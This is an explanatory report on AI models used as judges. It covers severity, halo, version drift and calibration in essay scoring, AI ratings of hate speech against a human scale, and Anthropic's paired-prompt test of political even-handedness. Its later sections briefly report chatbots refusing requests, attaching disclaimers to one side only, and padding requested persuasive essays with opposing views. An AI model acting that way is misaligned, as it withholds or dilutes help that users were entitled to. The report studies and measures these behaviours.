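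Severity could also mislead people who choose judges from a leaderboard. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again by quadratically weighted kappa. Several judges swapped places with their neighbours in the ranking, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for the ranking, because the judges' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38 and the test could detect only a reversal larger than half that range.

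Jiao, Song and Lee found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), which compared ten AI judges with two certified human raters on 120 texts by 30 American students of Chinese. The detailed results are in the preprint, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025). On a scale from 0 to 6, the harshest AI judge, Gemini 2.0, gave an average score of about 2.5 for overall quality, and the most lenient, ChatGPT 3.5, gave about 3.6. This gap is 18% of the scale, near the low end of Sunkavalli's English results. The two humans differed by 7% of the scale, much more than the trained raters in ASAP.

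The spread among the AI judges may be narrower because a human rater first showed them sample texts with scores, whereas Sunkavalli's judges got only a rubric. Jiao and colleagues also looked for central tendency. For overall scores, they found slight signs of it in the two humans, whose infit values were about 0.6, but no clear sign in the AI judges. They warn that the sample is too small to rank the models.

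In both studies, most AI judges were harsher than the humans. But in *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper that also used the facet model, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on English essays.

### Why rerunning a judge doesn't make it accurate

If a judge gives an essay 520 points, running it again and averaging seems a natural way to get a better score. Whether it helps depends on where the error comes from. Generalizability theory, which Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied to AI and human raters, divides the variance of scores into components, one for each source. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. These are Sunkavalli's components for the Portuguese essays:

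| Component | What it measures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Some essays get higher scores from all judges | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | Essays on some topics get higher scores | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge | Some judges are harsher with all essays | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and topic | A judge is harsher on some topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge and essay | A judge rates a particular essay unusually high or low | 3,471 | 14.3% |
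| Rerun | The same judge gives the same essay another score | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Reruns reduce only the last component. Suppose someone uses one randomly chosen judge to estimate the average score from a very large panel of similar judges. The error comes from the last four rows, which add up to 9,641, so the typical error is the square root of that, or 98 points. Averaging three runs divides the last component, 1,877, by three and lowers the typical error to 92 points. No number of reruns can lower it below 88.

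Averaging one score from each of the 12 judges works much better. If the 12 are like a random sample from that large panel, this divides all four components by 12 and leaves a typical error of 28 points. But this still estimates the average score AI judges would give, and these 12 averaged 88 points below the human scores (the matching numbers are a coincidence). Adding more judges of the same kind would only make the estimate of that low average more precise.

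Reports on AI judges often give a reliability coefficient that measures only self-consistency. Sunkavalli calculated one, called φ(k), for a judge that scores every essay k times:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + rerun variance / k)

With the figures in the table, φ is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 judges needed only one run to reach 0.80, a common standard for reliability, and the other three needed two. Severity doesn't appear in the formula, so a judge that takes 189 points off every essay can still have a φ close to 1.

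Much of the variation between reruns came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of 0, one judge gave the same scores every time. But no judge's average moved by more than 9 points, so the harsh judges remained harsh.

If the judges were scoring political answers and only some of them favoured left-leaning ones, that difference would be part of the "judge and essay" row. A preference that all 12 shared would be part of the "essay" row, just as it ends up in the quality estimates of a facet model.

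### A halo result that reversed

The judges gave all five criteria scores in one reply, so one impression could easily affect them all. Raw correlations between criteria also include true halo (real correlation between the qualities being scored), so Sunkavalli worked with the residuals of the facet model. The residuals for grammar and argument correlate if a judge who scores an essay higher than the model predicts on one tends to do the same on the other.

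On the Portuguese essays, the judges' residuals had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. The human figures came from two sets of English essays that had separate scores for different traits. The correlations were 0.07 or less in one set and 0.26 in the other, with a pooled value of 0.15. Under the registered rule, a difference of more than 0.10 counted as evidence that AI judges have more halo than people. The difference was 0.116, slightly above that threshold.

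But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters and put everyone into one model for each set. The result reversed:

| English essays | Median AI judge | Less affected human | More affected human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

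In both sets, no AI judge had more halo than the more affected human. The humans' halo figures had risen from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though their scores hadn't changed. One likely reason is that the combined model estimates each essay's quality mainly from the AI judges, who outnumber the humans. If a human likes an essay more than the AI judges do, all that person's trait scores will be above the prediction, which looks like halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans. Sunkavalli regards the question as open and admits that the check might never have been done if the first result had gone the other way.

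Scoring each criterion in a separate call worked better. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 Portuguese essays this way. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops for five of the six judges. Some of the drop may be noise, since random variation is independent across separate calls and weakens any correlation. The method also takes five times as many calls, which is probably worth it for a published fairness score.

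The problem also occurs outside essay scoring. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which AI judges grade chatbot answers, and found correlations above 0.93 between criteria. These are raw correlations, so part of them is true halo, but criteria that correlate this strongly provide little separate information. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with humans less on individual traits than on overall quality. Short lists of keywords generally worked better than long descriptions for trait scores, while long descriptions often worked better for overall scores.

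### When the provider replaces the judge

Some new model versions are harsher than their predecessors and others are more lenient, so nobody could have predicted the correction from the version number. In the table of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 is 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite is 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. Llama 4 is 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3, and Opus 4.6 is 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5.

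If a school had used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if their writing had not changed. Similarly, a chatbot's fairness score could fall from one report to the next because the company had updated its judge. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average. A single calibration would usually bring the result within 13 points of the truth.

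Agreement with humans (kappa) changed measurably in four of the five updates, and the fifth was inconclusive. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement stays the same. Someone watching only kappa would often notice a change, but wouldn't know whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

A better monitor is to have the old and new versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that using fixed items separates a change in the judge from a change in the material. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while kappa had only a 77% chance of detecting the largest.

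Detecting the 19-point shift in Opus required about 100 essays. The difference between versions varies across essays, with a standard deviation of 47 points in the most favourable case. The standard error of the average difference is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of essays, or 10.5 points for 20 essays and 4.7 for 100. A 19-point shift is therefore less than two standard errors with 20 essays and about four with 100.

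Some updates do more than shift the average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score research proposals in machine learning. Because they ran fixed copies of the models, they could rule out changes in the provider's software, which Sunkavalli couldn't. They found three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Calibration can repair a shift in the average like this one.
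- Gemma became harsher by 0.80 standard deviations on weak proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on strong ones. The average moved by only 0.11, so a monitor of averages could miss the change. The proposals need to be scored again, or the old version kept.
- Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. No calibration can recover differences that the scores no longer contain, so the new version shouldn't be used.

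Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 calls before the new judge goes into use. They chose the check's thresholds after seeing much of their data, but then tried it unchanged on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In this test, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the check recommended calibration. On a larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations. The two versions put 33% of these proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and calibration reduced this to 19%.

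### How much calibration can correct

Calibration means adjusting a judge's scores by comparing them with a human reference. Sunkavalli tried three methods on the Portuguese essays, learning the adjustment from up to 100 human-scored essays and testing it on 400 others.

A mean offset adds the same number of points to every score, so if a judge averages 148 points below the humans, every essay gets 148 more points. Linear equating multiplies each score by one number and adds another, so it can also widen or narrow the spread of scores. Equipercentile equating replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. For example, a score higher than 90% of the judge's scores becomes the score higher than 90% of the human ones.

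| Method | Average typical error of the 12 judges |
|---|---|
| No correction | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

The mean offset accounts for most of the reduction in error and needs few essays. The error fell to 167 with 10 essays and 162 with 30. The difference between the offset and linear equating is too small to be sure of.

The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180. On average, the uncorrected judges did worse than that. Their scores contained information about which essays were better, but their severity added more error than that information removed.

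The error stays high because the judges' scores have an average correlation of only about 0.52 with the human scores. The lowest error any straight-line correction can reach is the standard deviation of the human scores times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Here that is 180 × 0.85, or 154 points. Linear equating already achieved this, so more human-scored essays would hardly help.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile equating to overfitting, meaning that the method fits chance features of the 100 essays. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that stretching the judge's scores to match the spread of the human scores also stretches the judge's mistakes. Any method that does this has an expected error of 180 × √(2(1 − r)), or about 176, however many essays are used.

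Correcting for each judge's average difference from the human scores also changes which judge looks best. Without correction, Nova 2 Lite is closest to the human average and has one of the lowest typical errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the harshest and has the highest typical error. After correction, Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest error by a small margin, so severity is not a good reason to reject a judge whose scores can be calibrated.

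Errors of this size matter most at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points for Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. Without correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's. An offset estimated from 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed on the judge's score and failed on the human one, so 26% were still misclassified. Linear equating gave the same figures, and equipercentile equating misclassified 28%. A label such as "politically balanced" for every chatbot that scores at least 7 out of 10 would also be unreliable for chatbots near the cutoff, even after calibration.

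### When severity depends on quality

A mean offset assumes that the judge is equally harsh with all essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest fifth. Adding the panel's average shortfall of 88 points would correct the overall average but leave the weakest fifth 150 points too high and the strongest fifth 128 too low.

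Those figures exaggerate the problem. Human scores contain errors, so the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human overrated. Any other rater, however fair, would tend to score those essays lower. This regression to the mean makes every judge look too harsh with strong essays and too generous with weak ones.

The English essays have two human scores, which makes it possible to avoid this problem. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors are independent of the sorting. In two of the four sets, all 11 judges were still relatively generous to weak essays and relatively harsh on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth the typical judge was relatively generous to strong essays. Each task therefore needs its own check of whether an offset is enough.

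Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found squeezed scales in newer models too. They had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 English essays from 1 to 6, and 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. This comparison avoids the problem with regression to the mean because it doesn't sort the essays by human score. One model, Kimi K2.6, squeezed the scale even though its average differed from the human average by only 0.01 points. Correcting its scores by a mean offset would change almost nothing, and someone who saw only its average bias would conclude there was nothing to correct. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, likewise found that AI judges were more generous than humans to short or underdeveloped essays.

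Rangel and Davalos tried to correct the scale by using human-scored essays to learn the cutoff for each score. With 100 essays, this lowered the best model's weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.54, because a judge that uses only three or four whole numbers leaves few places to put the cutoffs. Averaging three models' scores gave finer steps and a kappa of 0.62. Adding essay length to that average raised kappa to 0.76, about the level of agreement between two humans.

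Length alone, with no AI judge, reached 0.69, higher than every open-weight model. Rangel and Davalos point out that human raters may simply reward length, so a correction that uses length may succeed by reproducing their habit. Calibrating an AI judge of political answers to human ratings could likewise reproduce the raters' politics.

Stronger models may need less correction. On 50 of the essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.75 without correction, close to the 0.745 reported for two humans. With so few essays, the true kappa could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

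A judge that uses a narrower range of scores for political answers could seem ideologically biased when it isn't. If most of the strong answers in a test happened to lean left, the judge would take more points off left-leaning answers only because they were strong. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning answers of equal quality avoids this error.

### What the human scores can support

The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has only one set of scores, and nobody knows who gave them or how the raters were trained. If those raters were generous, the AI judges would look harsher than they are. The typical errors and the 26% of misclassified essays depend on these human scores, but the 219-point spread doesn't, because it compares the judges with each other.

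The English essays are a better test of accuracy. Sunkavalli asked whether the best AI judge came closer to the human scores than the two trained raters came to each other. It did in only one of the four sets, so the audit didn't support the registered claim that AI judges are as accurate as a second human. In one set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, 66% of all essays got a pass from a trained rater but a fail from the median uncorrected judge. Only 4% got a pass from that rater but a fail from the other trained rater.

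Human marks aren't always a usable standard for AI judges. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI judges with human markers on 55 physics essays. The judges marked too low when they got only the essays, or the essays and the marking scheme. Adding examples with marks brought their scores much closer to the human scale, but the rank correlation with the human marks stayed between −0.02 and 0.11 for every model. The human markers barely agreed with each other either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. The judges had learned from the examples which marks were usual, but the markers had no common view of which essays were better. Anyone who calibrates a judge on political answers should therefore get at least two human scores for each answer, since a single score can't show whether markers agree.

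## Nine models rating hate speech on a scale set by humans

Few value-laden texts have even two human scores, but thousands of people have rated one large collection of social media comments. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They used a facet model to turn the ratings into a scale of hatefulness. In August 2026 Sachdeva and Boudol placed AI judges on that scale. This let them measure whether a judge's severity changes with the group of people a text is about, which the essay audits couldn't do.

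### Ten questions about each comment

The raters answered ten questions about every comment that mentioned a group. Nine questions have five possible responses, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech, and the possible responses are yes, no and unclear. Kennedy and colleagues estimated how difficult each question is, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people give it a high rating:

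| Question | What it asks about the comment | Difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative is it? | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful is it to the group? | −2.26 |
| Attack/defend | Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Insult | Does it insult the group? | −0.94 |
| Status | Does it call the group inferior or superior? | −0.51 |
| Dehumanize | Does it dehumanize the group? | 0.61 |
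| Humiliate | Does it humiliate the group? | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Is it hate speech? | 0.86 |
| Violence | Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Does it call for killing a large part of the group? | 3.11 |

A higher rating means more hateful, so a severe rater, who gives low ratings, sees less hate. People usually call a moderator strict for seeing more of it.

Each rater judged 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, which linked all the raters into one network. The human scale still reflects who the raters were. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, report that over 80% were white. Quality checks removed about a quarter of the raters, leaving 8,472, but agreement was still low. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was below 0.5 for every question before the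 researchers merged some of the responses.

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same ten questions to nine models. In their main analysis, they fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values derived from human ratings. They estimated only the severity of each model and the scale steps.

### More ready to flag than the median human

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they flagged signs of hatefulness more readily. The last column of the table converts each severity into the factor by which the model's odds of choosing the next more hateful response exceed those of a rater with a severity of zero.

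| Model | Capability index | Severity (logits) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | −0.18 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | −0.26 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | −0.40 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.43 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | −0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | −0.54 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.6 | −0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | −0.76 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | −1.27 | 3.6 |

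These severities come from 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. The human raters saw known slurs underlined, with a note naming the group that the word might insult. The models' instructions do not mention any underlining or notes. If the underlining affected the gap, it probably narrowed it, since people who recognise a slur are more likely to flag it.

The capability index is a general measure published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity and capability had a correlation of 0.52, so the more capable models tended to flag less. Capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity (0.52 squared), and models from the same company could differ a lot. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better models may make finer distinctions, or that companies may have changed how they train them. The correlation doesn't show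 which explanation is right, because the more capable models are mostly also the newer ones. It does mean that the more capable models are closer to the median Mechanical Turk worker of 2019, which is an improvement only if those workers' threshold for hate speech was right.

### Literal about genocide, broad about hate

A single severity value for each model doesn't capture the large differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. On the hate speech question, every model flagged more readily than its overall severity would predict. On "dehumanize", "violence" and "genocide", the models generally flagged less readily than predicted.

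One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of the human raters called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment was about violence against disabled people. About 88% of both the humans and the models called it violent, but 75% of the humans also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models.

The models seem to have read these questions more literally than the human raters did. The genocide question asks about the deliberate killing of a large group of people, and a comment can be violent without calling for that. The human raters generally blurred such distinctions. Kennedy and colleagues had sorted the reference comments into levels in advance, but the human scores barely differed between hostile and dehumanizing comments, or between violent and genocidal ones. On these questions, the models arguably followed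 the rubric better than the people who set the scale.

The hate speech question's definition requires malicious language that targets people because of who they are. But according to Sachdeva and Boudol, the models tended to answer yes whenever negative language appeared near the name of a group, perhaps because of safety training.

AI judges can agree closely with each other and still differ from people. On the hate speech question, the models had an alpha of 0.86 with each other, the second highest of the ten questions, but their average weighted kappa with the median human response was 0.70, the lowest of the ten. A company that checked its AI judges only against each other would wrongly conclude that the hate speech label was among the most trustworthy.

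### When the models set the scale

Most users of AI judges have no human scale to anchor to, so the judges' own ratings determine what a high score means. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this situation by fitting the facet model to the nine models' ratings alone, for 5,990 comments. The ranking of the comments hardly changed (its correlation with the human ranking was 0.92). But "dehumanize", "violence" and "genocide" moved much further up the scale, and "hate speech" moved down.

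The models require more than humans do before they call a comment genocidal, and greater consistency alone does not explain the difference. Consistent raters stretch any Rasch scale, because less noise makes the same differences look larger in logits, but that would have stretched the whole scale, and the milder questions kept about the same spacing. A comment could therefore keep its rank on the new scale even though the questions that give its score meaning had moved.

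The models' ratings also showed a problem with the response options. A question with five responses has four steps between them, and each step should be harder to cross than the one before. For example, it should take a more hateful comment to get from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". When a later step is easier to cross than an earlier one, the steps are disordered.

Suppose a simpler question has three responses (disagree, neither and agree), a comment's hatefulness exactly matches the question's difficulty, and the rater has a severity of zero. With steps at −1 and 1 logits, the rater chooses "neither" 58% of the time. If the steps are reversed, to 1 and −1, this falls to 16%, and "disagree" and "agree" get 42% each. With reversed steps, "neither" is not the most likely response to any comment, so the rater is in effect answering a yes/no question.

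The steps for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack/defend were in order. Insult and status each had one step out of order, and the steps for dehumanize, violence and genocide had no overall order. Human raters also had trouble with those last three questions, so the human scale reduces each to two responses.

The agreement scores didn't reveal this, since the models' alpha for "violence" was 0.76, higher than the humans' 0.70. If all nine models jump from "strongly disagree" to "agree" on the same comments, they agree almost perfectly while hardly using the responses in between. An average of 3 out of 5 would then mostly mean that some ratings were low and others high, not that the comments were moderately violent. Merging the unused responses fixes the problem, but someone has to check the steps between responses to notice it.

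### Asking about genocide first

The order of the questions also affected the models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most models became more severe, meaning that they flagged less. Kim found that the order of criteria also changes how much halo human essay raters show.

The change was significant only for Llama, GPT-OSS, Grok and MiniMax, the four least capable of the nine models. Reversing the order divided the odds of a more hateful response by 1.31 for MiniMax and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS. A GPT-OSS rating that had been equally likely to be "agree" or "strongly agree" would become "strongly agree" only 35% of the time. This shift of 0.61 logits would move GPT-OSS's severity from −0.76 to about −0.15, slightly more severe than GPT-5.4 was with the original order. The ranking of judges by severity therefore depends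 partly on which order is used.

Asking each question in a separate call avoids order effects, but it can also change severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol retested models this way, most moved by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax went from −0.40 to −1.03.

### Severity that changes with the target group

To test for differential severity, Sachdeva and Boudol reused the 5,990 comments. Each had been rated by at least four people, at least 75% of whom agreed on the single group it was about. The comments covered 14 groups, defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexuality. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the facet model for each of the 126 combinations of rating model and group, like the φ for political direction described earlier.

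Of these terms, 82 were significant at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, whereas chance alone would produce only about 13. Some of the 82 effects may still be small, since many terms are based on thousands of ratings and a large sample makes small differences significant.

Sachdeva and Boudol report the terms as odds ratios, which are easy to read the wrong way round. The extra term is added to severity, so an odds ratio above 1 means that the model needs more before it flags a comment about that group. Suppose a model would otherwise be equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree". With an odds ratio of 1.5, its chance of choosing "strongly agree" falls to 40%. With an odds ratio of 0.8, it rises to 56%. These were the main patterns:

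| Comments about | Odds ratios | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | Flag more readily |
| Jews | Below 1 for most models | Mostly flag more readily |
| Gay people | Generally above 1, most of them significant | Flag less readily |
| Black people | Generally above 1 for the more capable models, below 1 for the less capable | Differ by capability |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms, so their severity depended most on the target group.

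An odds ratio compares a model's severity toward comments about one group with its own overall severity, not directly with a typical person's. Suppose Llama had an odds ratio of 1.3 for comments about gay people. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26, so its severity for those comments would be −1.27 + 0.26, or about −1.0. It would still flag them far more readily than the median human, though less readily than it flags comments about other groups. The ratios show that a comment about gay people has to be more hateful on the human scale than one about Muslims to get the same rating from the same model, but they can't show that any model ignores hatred of gay people.

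### Bias in the models or in the humans

That last comparison depends on the human scale being equally accurate for both groups. If the human raters had underestimated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.3 logits, nine models that judged those comments perfectly would each have an odds ratio of 0.74 and look oversensitive. The result for Muslims is therefore equally consistent with a bias shared by all nine models and a bias among the human raters.

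Human error alone can't explain the result for Black people, however. If the human scores for comments about Black people are wrong, correcting them would multiply all nine models' odds ratios by roughly the same number, so the more capable and less capable models would still differ. At least some of the models therefore depart from the right standard, whatever it is.

The human raters did differ by group. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of comments about Black people and about white people in the same corpus. When the comment was about Black people, the odds of a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high for the typical Black rater and 0.97 times as high for the typical white rater. (In that paper a ratio above 1 means flagging more, the reverse of the 2026 study.) Individuals in both groups varied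 widely, and other rater characteristics, including politics, also made a difference.

Most raters were white, and a panel with more Black raters would probably have given comments about Black people higher scores. All nine odds ratios would then rise, and the more capable models would look even less likely to flag such comments. The 2022 paper calls these differences between people "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because bias implies a correct rating, and this task has none.

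Having members of the target group rate the same comments could help show where a departure comes from. If Muslim raters gave comments about Muslims scores close to the models', the models would disagree with the original panel but not with all human raters. Whether the people a comment is about should set the threshold would still be a question of values. They may better understand what an insult implies, but they may also be quicker to take offence.

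Asking a model to imagine being such a rater isn't a substitute for using a real one. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, told four small open-weight models to imagine being people with particular characteristics and rate comments from the same corpus. The models showed biases, but not the same ones as the people they were imitating. Larger models may do better.

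A second kind of evidence comes from changing only the group a sentence mentions, which requires no human scale of hatefulness. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) does this with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template has versions about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

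All four models in the test had a balanced accuracy above 95%, yet one missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations suggest this happened because they tended to treat disgust for "women like you" as personal dislike of one woman, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably close the gap.

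Wang and Song found no clear difference in how often the models missed hateful sentences about Muslims, gay people and Black people. This is some evidence that the patterns in the 2026 study of nine models come partly from the human scores, or from the kinds of comments people post about each group. Wang and Song give an example of the second cause, in which one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of the errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. On identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

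The swap test isn't conclusive, though. It used different models, and its sentences are mostly so explicit that the models got nearly all of them right. A modest difference in threshold would show up mainly on borderline comments. For those comments, it's also harder to defend the assumption that a sentence stays equally hateful when the group changes, since the same joke can have a different history for different groups. The most convincing test would have the nine models and raters from several groups score swapped versions of borderline comments.

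### How far this carries over to politics

Sachdeva and Boudol used one corpus, mostly in English, and ran each model once per comment. The models rated comments written by people, not answers from other models. The target groups in the analysis were not political, so a model that is quick to flag comments about Muslims might still be even-handed between left and right.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on the same hateful sentences about 125 groups, including ideological ones. OpenAI's moderation tool gave these sentences an average score of 0.81 out of 1 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when they were about "woke people". Mistral's tool gave 0.97 and 0.94. OpenAI's gap may reflect a policy of protecting religion more than ideology, which many people would accept. Mistral's scores were so close to the maximum that they left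 little room for a gap.

But protecting people from abuse is a different task from grading their arguments. A judge could flag insults to socialists and conservatives equally and still score a conservative case against inheritance tax lower than an equally good socialist case for it.

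## AI graders of political even-handedness

Sachdeva and Boudol could check AI judges of hate speech against thousands of human raters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests chatbots for political bias without such a reference. It sends a chatbot two requests for the same kind of help, one from each of two opposing political sides, and an AI judge decides whether both sides got equally good help.

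### How paired prompts work

A paired prompt consists of two requests on one topic from opposing sides. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher inheritance tax, and the other for one against it. The chatbot answers them in separate conversations, and the judge reads both answers together. A chatbot can pass by writing two thoroughly one-sided essays, as long as they are about equally good.

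Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version of this test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests include essays, stories, jokes and questions about which research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers on three criteria:

- Even-handedness: the judge decides whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. It looks at evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, originality and craft in stories, and accuracy and clarity in explanations.
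- Opposing perspectives: the judge rates how heavily an answer qualifies its position with counterarguments, caveats and doubts. The scale runs from 1 (not at all) to 5 (so heavily that the position is hard to make out).
- Refusals: the judge rates whether the chatbot did what the user asked, regardless of any warnings it added.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes that accompany the code, explains how these judgments become percentages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Anthropic reads the probability that the judge gives to the option "similarly helpful". If it is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed, so a pair at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

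Pairing corrects for ordinary severity, since a judge that is strict with every essay is strict with both essays in a pair. It doesn't correct for differential severity, such as when a judge undervalues right-leaning essays. If a chatbot writes two equally good essays, this judge rates the left-leaning one higher and marks the pair as uneven. If the right-leaning essay is slightly better, the judge rates the two as equal. A biased judge therefore gives better scores to chatbots whose bias is opposite to its own.

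The published percentage also doesn't show which side a chatbot favours. The judge records which answer in each pair was better, but the score counts only whether the pair was even. A chatbot whose uneven pairs all favour the left can get the same 95% as one whose uneven pairs are split equally between left and right, although only the first has an ideological bias.

### The scores of six models

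| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equally even-handed. It warns that the test covers only single answers to short prompts, gives every topic the same weight, and may produce somewhat different results when rerun.

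The last column of the table matters because a system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation, can change the result. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used their own test to measure the effect of such instructions on a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its score for balanced tone rose from 39% to 51%, and its score for helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%. Some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 in Anthropic's table may therefore come from Claude's system prompt.

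The test also assumes that both sides of a topic can get equally strong answers. If a user asks which research supports a position and there is hardly any, an honest answer will be weaker than the one for the other side, and a judge that follows the rubric will mark the pair as uneven. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy looked politically biased because the facts favoured one side. Anchor pairs have the same problem, because someone has to declare that two answers ought to be equal.

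### Later system cards

Anthropic now includes the test in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 more often treated one side more fully or attached disclaimers to only one side. Opus 5 also refused less often.

Scores for opposing perspectives have risen a lot. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. On Anthropic's website, with the system prompt, the figure was 59.5% for Opus 4.8 and 75.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic counts a higher figure as better. But under the 2025 rules, an answer counts only if the judge thinks it probably deserves a 4 or a 5, and a 5 means the answer's position is hard to make out. If those rules still apply, many people who asked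 for a persuasive essay got one that also presented opposing views. Phan and colleagues treat this measure as a matter of style and don't count it for or against a model.

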